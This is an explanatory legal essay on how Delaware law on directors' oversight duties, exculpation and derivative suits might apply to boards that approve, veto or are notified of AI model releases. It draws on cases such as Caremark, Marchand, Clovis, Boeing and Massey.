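# Director liability for AI model releases: Delaware oversight duties and board approval rights

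## How directors can be sued in Delaware, and the forms of board control over a release

Director liability is the personal legal responsibility of a company's board members for harm that results from how they govern it. In the United States, directors' duties are set by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, and many large American companies, including leading AI developers, are incorporated in Delaware. At such a developer, the decision to release an AI model to people outside the company may rest with its executives, its board, or both. If the model then does serious damage, the company may face fines, lawsuits and lost business, and its stockholders may try to recover the company's losses from the directors.

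Such a suit would probably rest on the oversight duty, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware case. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting legal and safety risks to the board, and must respond to the reports they receive. No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Any account of directors' legal risk in releasing a model is therefore an inference from cases about other products and from general Delaware corporate law.

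### Care, loyalty and bad faith

Directors owe the corporation a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, which the Delaware Supreme Court described in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before making a business decision and to act prudently, and they breach it only through gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to keep their own interests from conflicting with the corporation's.

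Courts rarely second-guess a board's decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors who made a decision acted loyally, in good faith and on adequate information. Open Casebook's *Aronson v. Lewis* traces this presumption to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which puts the board in charge of managing the company. A stockholder who wants a judge to examine a decision must first offer evidence against some part of the presumption, and a bad outcome is not such evidence. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers' reports, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. This defence would cover a board that read and believed its own staff's safety evaluation of a model.

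The duty of care once carried a real threat of damages. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints, stockholders of Trans Union sued its directors for approving a cash merger. The trial judge found that the board had informed itself well enough. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, and the directors faced personal liability for a sale from which they had taken no improper profit. Delaware's legislature responded the next year with section 102(b)(7), which lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter. Under the current text in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, the clause can remove a director's liability for money damages for breach of duty, with exceptions for:

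- breaches of the duty of loyalty
- acts or omissions not in good faith, intentional misconduct and knowing violations of law
- unlawful dividends and stock purchases
- transactions that brought the director an improper personal benefit

Officers can get only a narrower version of this protection. The protection applies only if the company's charter includes the clause, and it covers only money damages, so a court can still order a board to stop doing something.

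Where a company has such a clause, a director owes damages personally only for acting in bad faith. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a ruling of the Court of Chancery (Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes), described gross negligence as conduct akin to recklessness and held that even this was not enough to make a director liable for failed oversight. Bad faith requires an intentional dereliction of duty or a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities, so directors must know that they are not doing their job. Delaware courts treat bad faith as a form of disloyalty even when the director gains nothing by it.

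Suppose a board approves a model after ten minutes with a one-page summary and never asks about the tests that went badly. A court might call that grossly negligent, but with an exculpation clause the directors would still pay no damages. To recover damages despite the clause, a plaintiff has to prove a worse state of mind, for example that the directors knew they had no source of safety information, understood that they were supposed to have one, and decided to leave things as they were.

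In a suit on the company's behalf, the Delaware Code lets the company reimburse a director's legal expenses if the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct served the company's interests or at least did not oppose them. The company cannot reimburse a judgment or settlement payment, because it would be funding its own recovery. It may, however, buy insurance even for liabilities that it could not reimburse. If the insurer is the company's captive subsidiary, the policy must exclude deliberate fraud and knowing violations of law once a final court ruling has established them.

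### Suing on the company's behalf

Stockholders usually bring these claims through a derivative suit, on behalf of the company. In a passage quoted in Open Casebook's *The Basics*, the Delaware Supreme Court described it as two suits in one: the stockholder sues to make the corporation sue, and the corporation, through the stockholder, sues the people who are liable to it. The plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the events, and generally cannot settle or drop the case without the court's approval and notice to the other stockholders (Open Casebook, *Stockholder Litigation*). *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (Bulan, Davis and Hingorani, 2026) reports that about half of securities class actions, in which investors sue over their own losses, have a parallel derivative suit based on similar facts.

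Any recovery in a derivative suit goes to the company, because the suit is over the company's own loss. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. The settlement, which the court approved in March 2022, brought Boeing $237.5 million and a set of governance reforms. Compensation for the victims' families came separately, including a further $444.5 million that Boeing committed to pay them in a 2025 agreement with the US Department of Justice. Similarly, a person injured by an AI model would get nothing from a derivative suit over its release, and would need a different legal theory to hold a director liable.

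Because the claim belongs to the company, the board ordinarily decides whether to pursue it, even when the possible defendants sit on that board. Rule 23.1 of the Court of Chancery therefore requires a stockholder either to ask the board to sue (to "make demand") or to give specific reasons why asking would be futile. *Reviving Shareholder Voice by Redefining Pre-Suit Demand* (2025) describes these options as mutually exclusive. Plaintiffs generally plead futility, since making a demand leaves the decision with the directors, and a court will treat their refusal as a business judgment.

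*Zuckerberg* supplies the current test for futility. Facebook's board had approved a change in its share structure that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Stockholders brought a class action, and the company dropped the plan shortly before trial, having spent more than $20 million on its defence; it then paid the plaintiffs' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund brought a derivative suit to recover that money from the directors, without first making a demand. The Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should take the directors one by one and ask:

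1. whether the director received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct;
2. whether the director faces a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims;
3. whether the director lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half of the board, demand is futile and the stockholder may go ahead.

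Facebook had nine directors when the fund sued, so the fund had to disqualify five. On appeal, Facebook did not contest the disqualification of three, including Zuckerberg, and the fund conceded that two others were impartial. The fund therefore had to disqualify two of the remaining four. None of the four had a personal stake in the share plan, and the fund conceded that it had not pleaded bad faith or disloyalty against them, so the only remaining question was whether they were independent of Zuckerberg. The court found no good reason to doubt the independence of three of them. At least five of the nine directors could therefore consider a demand impartially, and the suit failed.

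The ruling matters for any board that votes on releases. Five of Facebook's nine directors had voted for the share plan, and the fund argued that a badly informed vote should by itself excuse demand. Earlier case law gave that argument some support, because careless votes exposed directors to damages before exculpation clauses existed. The court rejected the argument because, if the charter shields directors from damages for carelessness, a director who voted carelessly has little to fear from the suit and can still judge it fairly.

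Plaintiffs against listed companies face a further obstacle since a 2025 amendment to the statute, which created a heightened presumption that a director is disinterested if the board has found that director independent under stock exchange rules. In June 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will applied the presumption to demand futility in *Ayers v. Foley*, the first decision to interpret it, as Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* reports. The plaintiff had pointed to overlapping board seats and shared investments with the company's founder, who had received a $50 million stock grant. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption To Demand Futility* (2026), the court found those ties insufficient but let a claim about the directors' own pay proceed. A model release seldom brings a director a private benefit of that sort, so the parties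 to a suit over a release would probably argue mainly about the likelihood of liability, which depends on bad faith if the company has an exculpation clause.

### Why most suits end at the motion to dismiss

Defendants usually raise these points in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case on the complaint and related documents before the parties exchange evidence. Hamermesh and Wachter (2017), in *The Importance of Being Dismissive*, explain why Delaware's judges give this stage so much weight. In stockholder litigation, defendants bear almost all the cost of producing evidence, so a plaintiff with a weak case could extract a settlement by threatening to continue. Judges therefore demand detailed facts at the outset. Hamermesh and Wachter counted only five stockholder class or derivative suits involving public companies that the Court of Chancery resolved after trial from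 2011 through 2015.

Stockholders can look for those facts by inspecting certain company records before suing. In the latest Boeing case, which followed the loss of a panel from a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, pension funds obtained board papers and filed a complaint with ninety-five pages on what the directors had been reading. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. The papers showed that the board received regular safety reports and that management was working on the problems in them, and she found no basis for inferring bad faith. Ervine (2026) adds in *Duty of Oversight* that a well-documented process may persuade plaintiffs' lawyers not to file.

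Some oversight claims survive a motion to dismiss. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 decision about a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell, strengthened such claims. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw* counts nine Delaware opinions on them in roughly the three years after that decision, and in four the court refused to dismiss, though the sample is small. Trials are rarer. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) reported that the first trial of an oversight claim, also about Blue Bell, ended only in late March 2026, some thirty years after *Caremark*, the case that gave the duty its name.

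A claim that survives the motion is expensive to fight, which gives defendants a reason to settle, as they did in the earlier Boeing case. Much of a director's practical risk therefore depends on whether a plaintiff can use documents to describe bad faith in enough detail before any witness testifies. Sidley describes *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, in which a bankruptcy trustee took over the company's claims against its directors and officers and had access to all of its documents. Unlike a shareholder, a trustee in that position controls the claims and does not have to prove that asking the board to sue would be futile.

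### Five forms of control over a release

Boards can hold several kinds of authority over a model release. Delaware law has no special categories for them, so this section uses working definitions. The last column shows what happens if the board does nothing.

| Form | What the board may do | If the board does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | Say yes, without which the release cannot go ahead | The company does not release the model |
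| Veto right | Say no, and so stop a release that would otherwise go ahead | The release goes ahead |
| Delay right | Postpone a release for a time, without the last word on it | The release goes ahead on schedule |
| Reversal right | Withdraw or restrict a model after its release | The model stays available |
| Notice right | Learn of a release, with no specific power over it | The release goes ahead |

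A determined board gets its way with either an approval right or a veto, but the two can produce different results when the board is divided, absent or slow. Under the Delaware Code, a board acts by a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, normally more than half of all directors. Without a meeting, it can act only if every director consents in writing or electronically.

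If eight members of a nine-director board attend a meeting and split four to four over releasing a new model, the board has not acted. The company then cannot release the model if the board holds an approval right, but it can if the board holds a veto right. The same is true if the meeting is canceled, or if eight directors agree by email and the ninth does not reply. Low attendance can also make it easier for the board to act, because when only five of the nine directors are present, three votes are enough to approve or veto a release. Boards can also delegate the decision to a committee, which may consist of a single director.

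Under Section 141(a), a board's power extends beyond the rights on such a list, because the company's business and affairs are managed "by or under the direction of" the board. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors who hold only a notice right under an internal policy can still call a meeting, order the executives to hold a model back, and in most companies replace a chief executive who refuses. An outside investor's contractual consent rights, by contrast, cover only the actions they list. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses $700 Million Derivative Suit* describes a dispute in which the investor Alcon Research held such rights over major actions of Aurion Biotech, a biotechnology company.

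Boeing's board used both approval and reporting. The directors approved some decisions, such as a $100 million investment in a troubled supplier in October 2023. Under a reporting rule, the board or its safety committee was meant to be told of serious safety incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. The rule gave the directors no specific power, but the committee met within a day of the 2024 blowout to discuss the company's response, and twice more in the following week.

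The residual power has limits. A charter can move part of the board's authority to someone else. The matching duties then move with it, and the company's exculpation clause can protect the new holder as it would a director. Timing is the more common difficulty. Notice an hour before a launch leaves little time to assemble a majority, and notice afterwards may come too late if the company has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters, which anyone can then copy and run). The forms therefore differ less in ultimate power than in who has to act, and by when. Under an approval right, the people who want the release must win a majority of the board, whereas under the other four forms the people who want to stop it must do so.

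The exculpation statute doesn't clearly settle whether the form of board control changes a director's liability, because its exception covers "acts or omissions not in good faith". A director who votes yes and one who leaves a notice unread can both lose the clause's protection, and both keep it if they were merely careless. If the form of control matters, it must be through the evidence of what directors knew and what they chose to do about it. An approval vote leaves a date, briefing papers and a list of names, all of which a stockholder may be able to inspect before suing. Silence after a notice leaves much less evidence. The record of a vote may be the best evidence a plaintiff has that the directors knew of a danger, but it may also be the best evidence the directors have that they took the danger seriously.

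## The oversight cases from Caremark to Marchand and after

Nearly all of Delaware's law on oversight comes from rulings made before trial. The court in *Caremark* was reviewing a proposed settlement, and the courts in the later cases were ruling on motions to dismiss. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the stockholder's specific allegations are true, so many of the facts in these cases are untested allegations. The rulings still show which documents, and which gaps in the documents, a court will accept as signs of bad faith.

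### Caremark and the need for a reporting system

Caremark International was a health care company with ninety branches and about 7,000 employees. Part of its revenue came from Medicare and Medicaid, and federal law prohibited it from paying doctors to refer patients covered by those programs. Caremark could lawfully hire doctors as consultants or give them research grants, but some of those doctors also prescribed its products, so the payments could disguise kickbacks. In August 1994 a federal grand jury indicted the company over more than $1.1 million in payments to a Minneapolis doctor who distributed its growth hormone drug. The first stockholder complaint against the directors was dated the next day. Caremark later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements.

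Caremark's directors knew that the company had contracts with doctors, but nothing in the documents showed that they knew of any kickbacks. Under *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, a 1963 Delaware Supreme Court decision, that might have been enough to protect them from liability. Allis-Chalmers employees had broken antitrust law without the directors' knowledge, and the court held that a board with no cause for suspicion need not operate "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing.

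Allen (1996), then head of the Court of Chancery, read the older decision narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, taking it to mean that directors may assume their employees are honest until they have grounds to doubt it. In his view, a board still needed some source of information about the company's compliance with the law. Directors cannot supervise a business they know nothing about, and the Delaware Supreme Court's recent takeover decisions had stressed the seriousness of the board's role. Federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 had also sharply raised the penalties for corporate crime, while offering reductions to companies with compliance programs.

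Allen derived from this the duty to try in good faith to have a reporting system. He left the system's level of detail to the directors' business judgment and acknowledged that no system will catch every violation. Only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show the lack of good faith necessary for liability. His example was a board that made no attempt to have a reasonable reporting system. Allen thought that this demanding test would benefit stockholders, because capable people would be more willing to serve as directors. He dealt separately with losses that follow from a board's decisions, a distinction that matters for a board that votes on releases.

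Caremark's directors had done far more than the minimum required. Lawyers reviewed the company's guide to permissible contracts about once a year, regional officers had to approve each contract with a doctor, and employees could report illegal conduct to a hotline. A board committee had received an outside auditor's report that found no material weakness in the company's controls. Experts had told the directors that the contracts were contestable but lawful. Allen held that neither the size of the loss nor the fact that it came from a crime was enough to show a breach of duty. He called the claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement that brought governance changes and no money from the directors. The changes included a compliance committee of four directors, though Allen noted that Caremark already had a working committee of that kind.

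### Stone v. Ritter and the move to loyalty

Allen had described failed oversight as a breach of the duty of care. Exculpation clauses already protected directors from damages for carelessness, so it was unclear what effect his new duty had at a company with such a clause. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that question ten years later in Stone v. Ritter, a case about a bank.

Two customers of AmSouth Bancorporation had run a Ponzi scheme, in which the organizers pay earlier investors with later investors' money, through accounts at the bank, as Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter* recounts. AmSouth's employees had not filed the reports of suspicious activity that federal law requires. The bank paid some $50 million in fines and penalties, and stockholders brought a derivative suit against fifteen current and former directors, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2006).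 The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal of the suit. In doing so it adopted the *Caremark* standard and divided it into two branches, which Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) quotes. Directors can be liable if they:

1. utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls; or
2. set up such a system and then consciously failed to monitor it, so that they did not learn of problems that needed their attention.

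Both branches require bad faith.

As Gibson Dunn (2006) explains, the court in *Stone* also treated good faith as part of the duty of loyalty, not as a separate duty. This helped plaintiffs, because an exculpation clause does not cover disloyalty, but it also raised what they have to prove. Allen had written that a plaintiff could show that directors either knew or should have known of violations. After *Stone*, showing that a director should have known is not enough, because it proves only carelessness.

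AmSouth's directors fell under neither branch. The bank had policies against money laundering, but according to Quimbee, an employee did not follow them. The plaintiffs relied on a report by the accounting firm KPMG that described a compliance program with designated staff and periodic reports to the board. They also conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) reports that in that situation, a court measures good faith by what directors did to ensure a reasonable system existed and does not infer bad faith from a bad outcome.

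### Marchand and mission-critical risk

In Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), the retired law professor Charles Elson says the bar for liability was so high that, until *Marchand*, no one expected a board to be caught. Elson now sits on the board of Blue Bell Creameries, the company in that case.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a Texas company that made only ice cream. In early 2015, listeria bacteria in its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all of its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. The shutdown left it so short of cash that it accepted an investment that diluted its existing stockholders. One of them, Jack Marchand, inspected the company's records and sued.

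Study Buddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary for law students, describes repeated warnings to Blue Bell's management. Inspectors raised concerns about the condition of the company's facilities between 2009 and 2013. Five tests found listeria in 2013, an outside laboratory found it in January 2014, and the company had ten positive tests that year. According to VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Marchand alleged that the minutes of board meetings in the year before the outbreak never mentioned those reports. The directors first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after a limited recall, and then left the response to management.

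The minutes and other records supported an inference that the board had no way of its own to learn about food safety. Mundiya, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard*, and Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) set out the allegations that persuaded the court. Blue Bell had:

- no board committee responsible for food safety
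- no process that required management to report to the board on it
- no schedule for the board to consider it at regular intervals
- no sign in the minutes that the board regularly discussed it

Management had passed on some favorable information about food safety, but not the reports that gave a much worse picture.

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and inspections, and its managers regularly told the board about operations. The lower court thought Marchand was complaining that an existing system had not worked well. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that managers discuss operations at almost every company's board meetings, so if that were enough, the oversight duty would have no practical content. In a passage that Goodwin quotes, the court said the board must at least make a good faith effort, "i.e., try,"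 to put a reasonable board-level system in place.

The directors also argued that Blue Bell had complied with food safety rules and that government inspectors visited its plants. According to Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019), the court held that this showed at most that management was nominally following certain requirements. It did not show that the board had any way to find out whether the ice cream was safe.

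Food safety was so important in this case because Blue Bell depended entirely on a product that people eat. The court called it "essential and mission critical". Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's holding that a plaintiff can support an inference of bad faith by pleading that a board made no effort to stay informed about such a compliance issue. The board still has wide discretion over how to get the information. The ruling also depended partly on demand futility, because W.J. Rankin's vote could have decided whether the company sued its managers, and the lower court had treated him as an independent director. The Delaware Supreme Court doubted his independence because he owed his career to the family that ran Blue Bell.

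A developer that earns most of its money from AI models depends on them much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, so a court might well treat their safety as mission-critical. An approval right alone would not meet the requirement in *Marchand*. Directors could vote on every release and still have no system for learning about failed safety tests if executives gave them only a revenue forecast and a publicity plan. A board with only a notice right would be in a stronger position under the first branch of *Caremark* if each notice included the safety test results, including failures.

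### Clovis and the board that read the data

Oversight claims can also survive a motion to dismiss against directors who received a great deal of information. *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) identifies *Clovis*, decided in October 2019, as the first case after *Marchand* in which an oversight claim did so.

Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market and no sales revenue. Its prospects depended mainly on rociletinib, a lung cancer drug it was racing to get approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before AstraZeneca's Tagrisso. *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019) sets out the stockholders' account. Clovis had agreed to run its clinical trial under a widely used protocol called RECIST. The main measure of success was the response rate, the share of patients whose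 tumors shrank by a meaningful amount. Under RECIST, a patient counted as a response only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage, but Clovis was also counting patients without a confirming scan.

The stockholders had obtained about 3,000 pages of company documents before suing, so they could compare what the directors read with what Clovis told the public.

| Date | What the board saw | What Clovis told the public |
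|---|---|---|
| Summer 2014 | A response rate of 58%, which management said would improve as patients had their second and third scans | 58% |
| Late 2014 | A rate marked "Unconfirmed", then a forecast of less than 60% and possibly less than 50% | 67% in November |
| April 2015 | 53.3% in the best group of patients and as low as 37.1% in others | 59% in a medical journal the next day |
| October 2015 | About 46%, with a label showing that it included unconfirmed responses | 60% in early November |

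In July 2015 Clovis raised more than $316 million by selling shares. Every director signed the prospectus, which gave a response rate of 60%. A week earlier, management had received final trial data showing a rate of 42%. In November the company disclosed that the confirmed rate might be as low as 28%. Its stock immediately fell 70%, and Clovis abandoned its application for approval the following May.

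Slights, a judge of the Court of Chancery, found that the stockholders had not shown the lack of a reporting system, as the first branch of *Stone* requires. Clovis had a board committee responsible for regulatory compliance, and the directors reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. The claim survived on the second branch. Slights wrote that a red flag must be visible to a careful observer, and that a careful observer watches the company's mission-critical regulatory issues. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019), in *In re Clovis*, single out his statement that boards must exercise oversight "more rigorously" when outside regulations govern a company's mission-critical operations. Slights also noted that failing to monitor compliance with positive law is more likely to lead to liability than failing to monitor ordinary business risk.

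The directors replied that the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed responses was too technical for them to have noticed. Slights found it reasonable to infer that they had understood it. Several had long careers in medicine or biotechnology, one was a Harvard medical professor who had led clinical trials, and the slides labeled the figures. The company had also used the response rate to raise money. He thought the slides should at least have prompted questions, and for the same reason he refused, at that stage, to let the directors rely on management's reports. Good faith reliance therefore protects directors less when the reports themselves contain the warning.

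*Clovis* is the closest precedent for a board that reads test results before an AI model's release. Suppose a developer has committed to a testing protocol that regulators require it to follow. The directors see a slide reporting that staff skipped the hardest tests, but they say nothing when the company announces that the model passed the full set. A plaintiff could describe their position in much the same terms as that of the *Clovis* directors, and the argument would be easier to make if some of them were machine learning experts.

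The comparison is limited because the red flag in *Clovis* was that management was breaking the protocol and misreporting the results to the public. A disappointing response rate alone would not have been enough. A board that reads a bad evaluation, asks about it and decides to release the model anyway has not ignored it in the same way. The ruling also did not depend on a formal right to approve the trial data, although the directors had signed an annual report and a prospectus containing figures that their own board papers contradicted.

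Slights also warned about causation. If rociletinib did not work well enough, better oversight could not have saved it, and the stockholders would struggle to show that the directors had caused the loss. The plaintiff in a case about an AI model would also have to connect the oversight failure to the company's losses, perhaps by showing that an attentive board would have delayed the release or changed the safeguards.

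### Boeing and the decision not to ground the 737 MAX

The first Boeing case, from 2021, combined the failures in *Marchand* and *Clovis*. The 737 MAX had flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled that the stockholders had adequately pleaded both branches of *Stone*. She dismissed the later Boeing suit in 2026.

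On the first branch, Boeing had no board committee responsible for aircraft safety until after the second crash. The risks its audit committee dealt with were mainly financial. The board set aside no regular time to discuss safety and had no procedure for hearing employees' safety complaints. Management occasionally mentioned safety to the directors, at its own discretion and usually in connection with production or business. Boeing was closely regulated, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft. But Zurn followed *Marchand* in holding that a product's apparent compliance does not show that the board was overseeing its safety.

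On the second branch, Zurn treated the Lion Air crash as a red flag. The directors knew about the crash, and Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured them that the aircraft was safe. They first discussed the crash as a group more than three weeks later, on an optional telephone call. In February 2019 the board postponed any investigation of its own while regulators carried out theirs. The plane stayed in service until regulators grounded it, three days after the second crash.

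Board records contained no sign that the directors had considered grounding the aircraft after the first crash. David Calhoun, the board's lead independent director, later told journalists that the board had considered it and had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash. The stockholders alleged that both statements were false. Zurn accepted that allegation for purposes of the motion and reasoned that the false account suggested the directors knew what they should have been doing.

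Boeing's directors had the power to press for the plane's withdrawal, which is comparable to a reversal right over an AI model. That power did not help them, because they had no system for gathering the information they needed to use it and did not discuss using it after the first warning. The stockholders would have had a weaker case if the minutes had recorded a real debate, with advice from engineers and reasons for keeping the aircraft in service, even if the directors reached the wrong conclusion.

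### McDonald's and the officers who report to the board

Directors usually learn about safety from the company's officers. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe an oversight duty too. McDonald's stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources until 2019. They alleged that he ignored evidence of widespread sexual harassment, including complaints to the federal employment regulator and a strike by restaurant workers, and that he harassed employees himself.

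Laster relied on the Delaware Supreme Court's earlier holding that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. He added that a board's reporting system depends on officers, who are usually the first to see a problem and can either deal with it or report it. An officer's duty normally covers only that officer's own area, so the head of human resources must watch for harassment and the chief executive for problems anywhere in the company. An officer may still have to report an especially serious warning from outside that area. As with directors, the plaintiff must show bad faith.

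Laster dismissed the claims against the directors in March 2023 because the directors had responded to the warnings by hiring consultants, changing policies and improving training. The claim against Fairhurst also failed, because those directors could decide impartially whether the company should sue him and the stockholders had not first made a demand on the board. The two rulings suggest that if an AI developer's head of safety testing knowingly hid alarming results, that officer could be liable for bad faith, while directors who had set up a reasonable oversight system and had no reason to suspect the concealment would have a strong defense.

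### How often oversight claims survive

The best available count is still Richards, Layton & Finger's, in which oversight claims survived in four of nine opinions. If the nine were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying survival rate would run from about 14% to 79%.

The count covers only suits that led to an opinion. It leaves out cases that settled earlier and cases that stockholders never filed because the company's documents gave them too little to work with. The share of corporate disasters that end with a surviving claim against directors must therefore be much lower than four in nine. But the rate may be a fair guide for a board whose stockholders have already found damaging documents.

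Since *Marchand*, courts have also refused to dismiss claims about opioid shipments at the drug distributor Cencora, user data at Meta and sexual misconduct at the real estate company eXp World Holdings, according to Bloomberg Law. The first two cases ended in nine-figure settlements. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes another refusal, from September 2025, which let claims proceed against both directors and officers. These examples show that *Marchand* was not an isolated case, but without a matching list of dismissals they don't show how often such claims survive.

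When a complaint survives a motion to dismiss, the court has decided only that the alleged facts, if true, would support a reasonable inference of bad faith. The directors can still dispute those facts and avoid liability. The Blue Bell trial in early 2026 shows how much the evidence can change once witnesses testify. Marchand's case had relied heavily on what the board minutes left out. Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed food safety and sanitation reports and that the board met every month and kept detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026).

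Other evidence was worse for the company than the minutes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026), a vice president testified that Blue Bell found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale. That is strong evidence against an executive, but it supports a claim against the other directors only if they knew about it or deliberately avoided finding out. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026) describes how Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook pressed the company's leaders on what they knew about the danger and when. Just after the trial, Bloomberg Law thought a ruling for the directors was highly probable, even though their testimony about how warnings reached the board had drawn some skepticism from the court.

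## The view that approving releases increases directors' exposure

A director who wanted to limit personal legal risk might prefer never to vote on a model's release. An approval right could make it easier for a stockholder to prove what the director knew, connect the director's conduct to the company's loss, and find documents about both before suing.

Before directors vote on releasing an AI model, they normally read a file, which might contain safety test results, staff objections and legal advice. Caremark's directors were in a strong position partly because no document showed that they knew of any kickbacks. A director who votes to release a model after reading that it gives working instructions for a chemical weapon can't claim ignorance.

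A vote also makes the release the board's own act. If executives release a model on their own authority, a stockholder must blame the directors for failing to intervene. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Denying Application to Certify Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick repeated her earlier observation that several questions about such oversight claims remained open, including how a plaintiff must show that bad-faith inaction caused a loss and which side has to prove it. If the board must approve releases, part of the causal link is clear, because the company could not have released the model without the directors' votes.

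Finally, a vote creates evidence about individual directors, since the minutes may record who dissented. Judges assess demand futility one director at a time, so a plaintiff who can match each director to a vote and briefing papers can rely less on inference.

Even so, a director who knowingly accepts a risk has not necessarily acted in bad faith. The argument for greater exposure is much stronger when directors know that a release would break the law.

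### Massey and knowing illegality

The leading case on knowing illegality concerns Massey Energy, a coal mining company. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in the country's deadliest mining accident in 40 years. Stockholders sued the directors and officers on the company's behalf. Massey's board then agreed to sell the company to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. The stockholders asked the Court of Chancery to block the merger, partly because Alpha would take over their claims without paying for them. The judge therefore had to estimate how strong the claims were.

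*In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011) described a company with a long record of violations. In 2008 the company pleaded guilty to willfully violating safety standards after a fire that killed two miners, and paid $20 million to settle a federal suit alleging 4,500 violations of its water permits. A settlement with stockholders that year also required the board to set up a safety committee that reported to it every quarter. Safety citations kept rising, and in 2009 the federal mine safety agency issued 10,653 citations and orders against the company.

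Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, thought he understood mine safety better than the regulators did. In a 2005 memo he told mine superintendents to ignore any request to do anything other than "run coal", such as building ventilation structures. He wrote a few days later that he had not meant to put profit ahead of safety. An investigation commissioned by West Virginia's governor found that the company could have prevented the 2010 explosion. The investigators blamed poor ventilation, too little of the crushed limestone that keeps coal dust from igniting, and badly maintained water sprayers.

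The stockholders alleged that Blankenship had deliberately put production ahead of safety law and that the independent directors had made only token efforts to correct him. Strine thought these claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss. Delaware lets companies pursue only lawful business by lawful means, so a director who knowingly causes a company to break the law for profit is disloyal to it, even if the plan makes money. Directors who think a rule is foolish can lobby to change it, but they must try in good faith to make the company obey it until it changes. Strine added that, at this early stage of a suit, directors of a company that has repeatedly broken the law cannot rely on the mere appearance of a compliance effort.

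This reasoning has become known as a Massey claim. It fits an approval right closely because a board that votes for a release it knows to be illegal has directly caused the violation. Neither an exculpation clause nor evidence that the directors expected the release to benefit stockholders would protect them.

However, Massey's stockholders accused the independent directors of failing to use their authority over management, a claim that did not depend on a vote. The directors had allegedly left Blankenship in charge and changed nothing of substance while the violations continued. They had the power to replace him, as most boards do. Directors who hold only a notice right could face the same accusation if they learned that executives were releasing models illegally.

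Strine was also cautious about whether the stockholders could prove their case. They would have to show what each director knew, and independent directors have less reason than managers to trade compliance for profit. Strine saw some tension even in the idea that Blankenship, the chief executive, would seek profit by knowingly risking the destruction of a profitable mine. Directors of an AI developer could similarly say that they would never have knowingly approved a release that might ruin the company.

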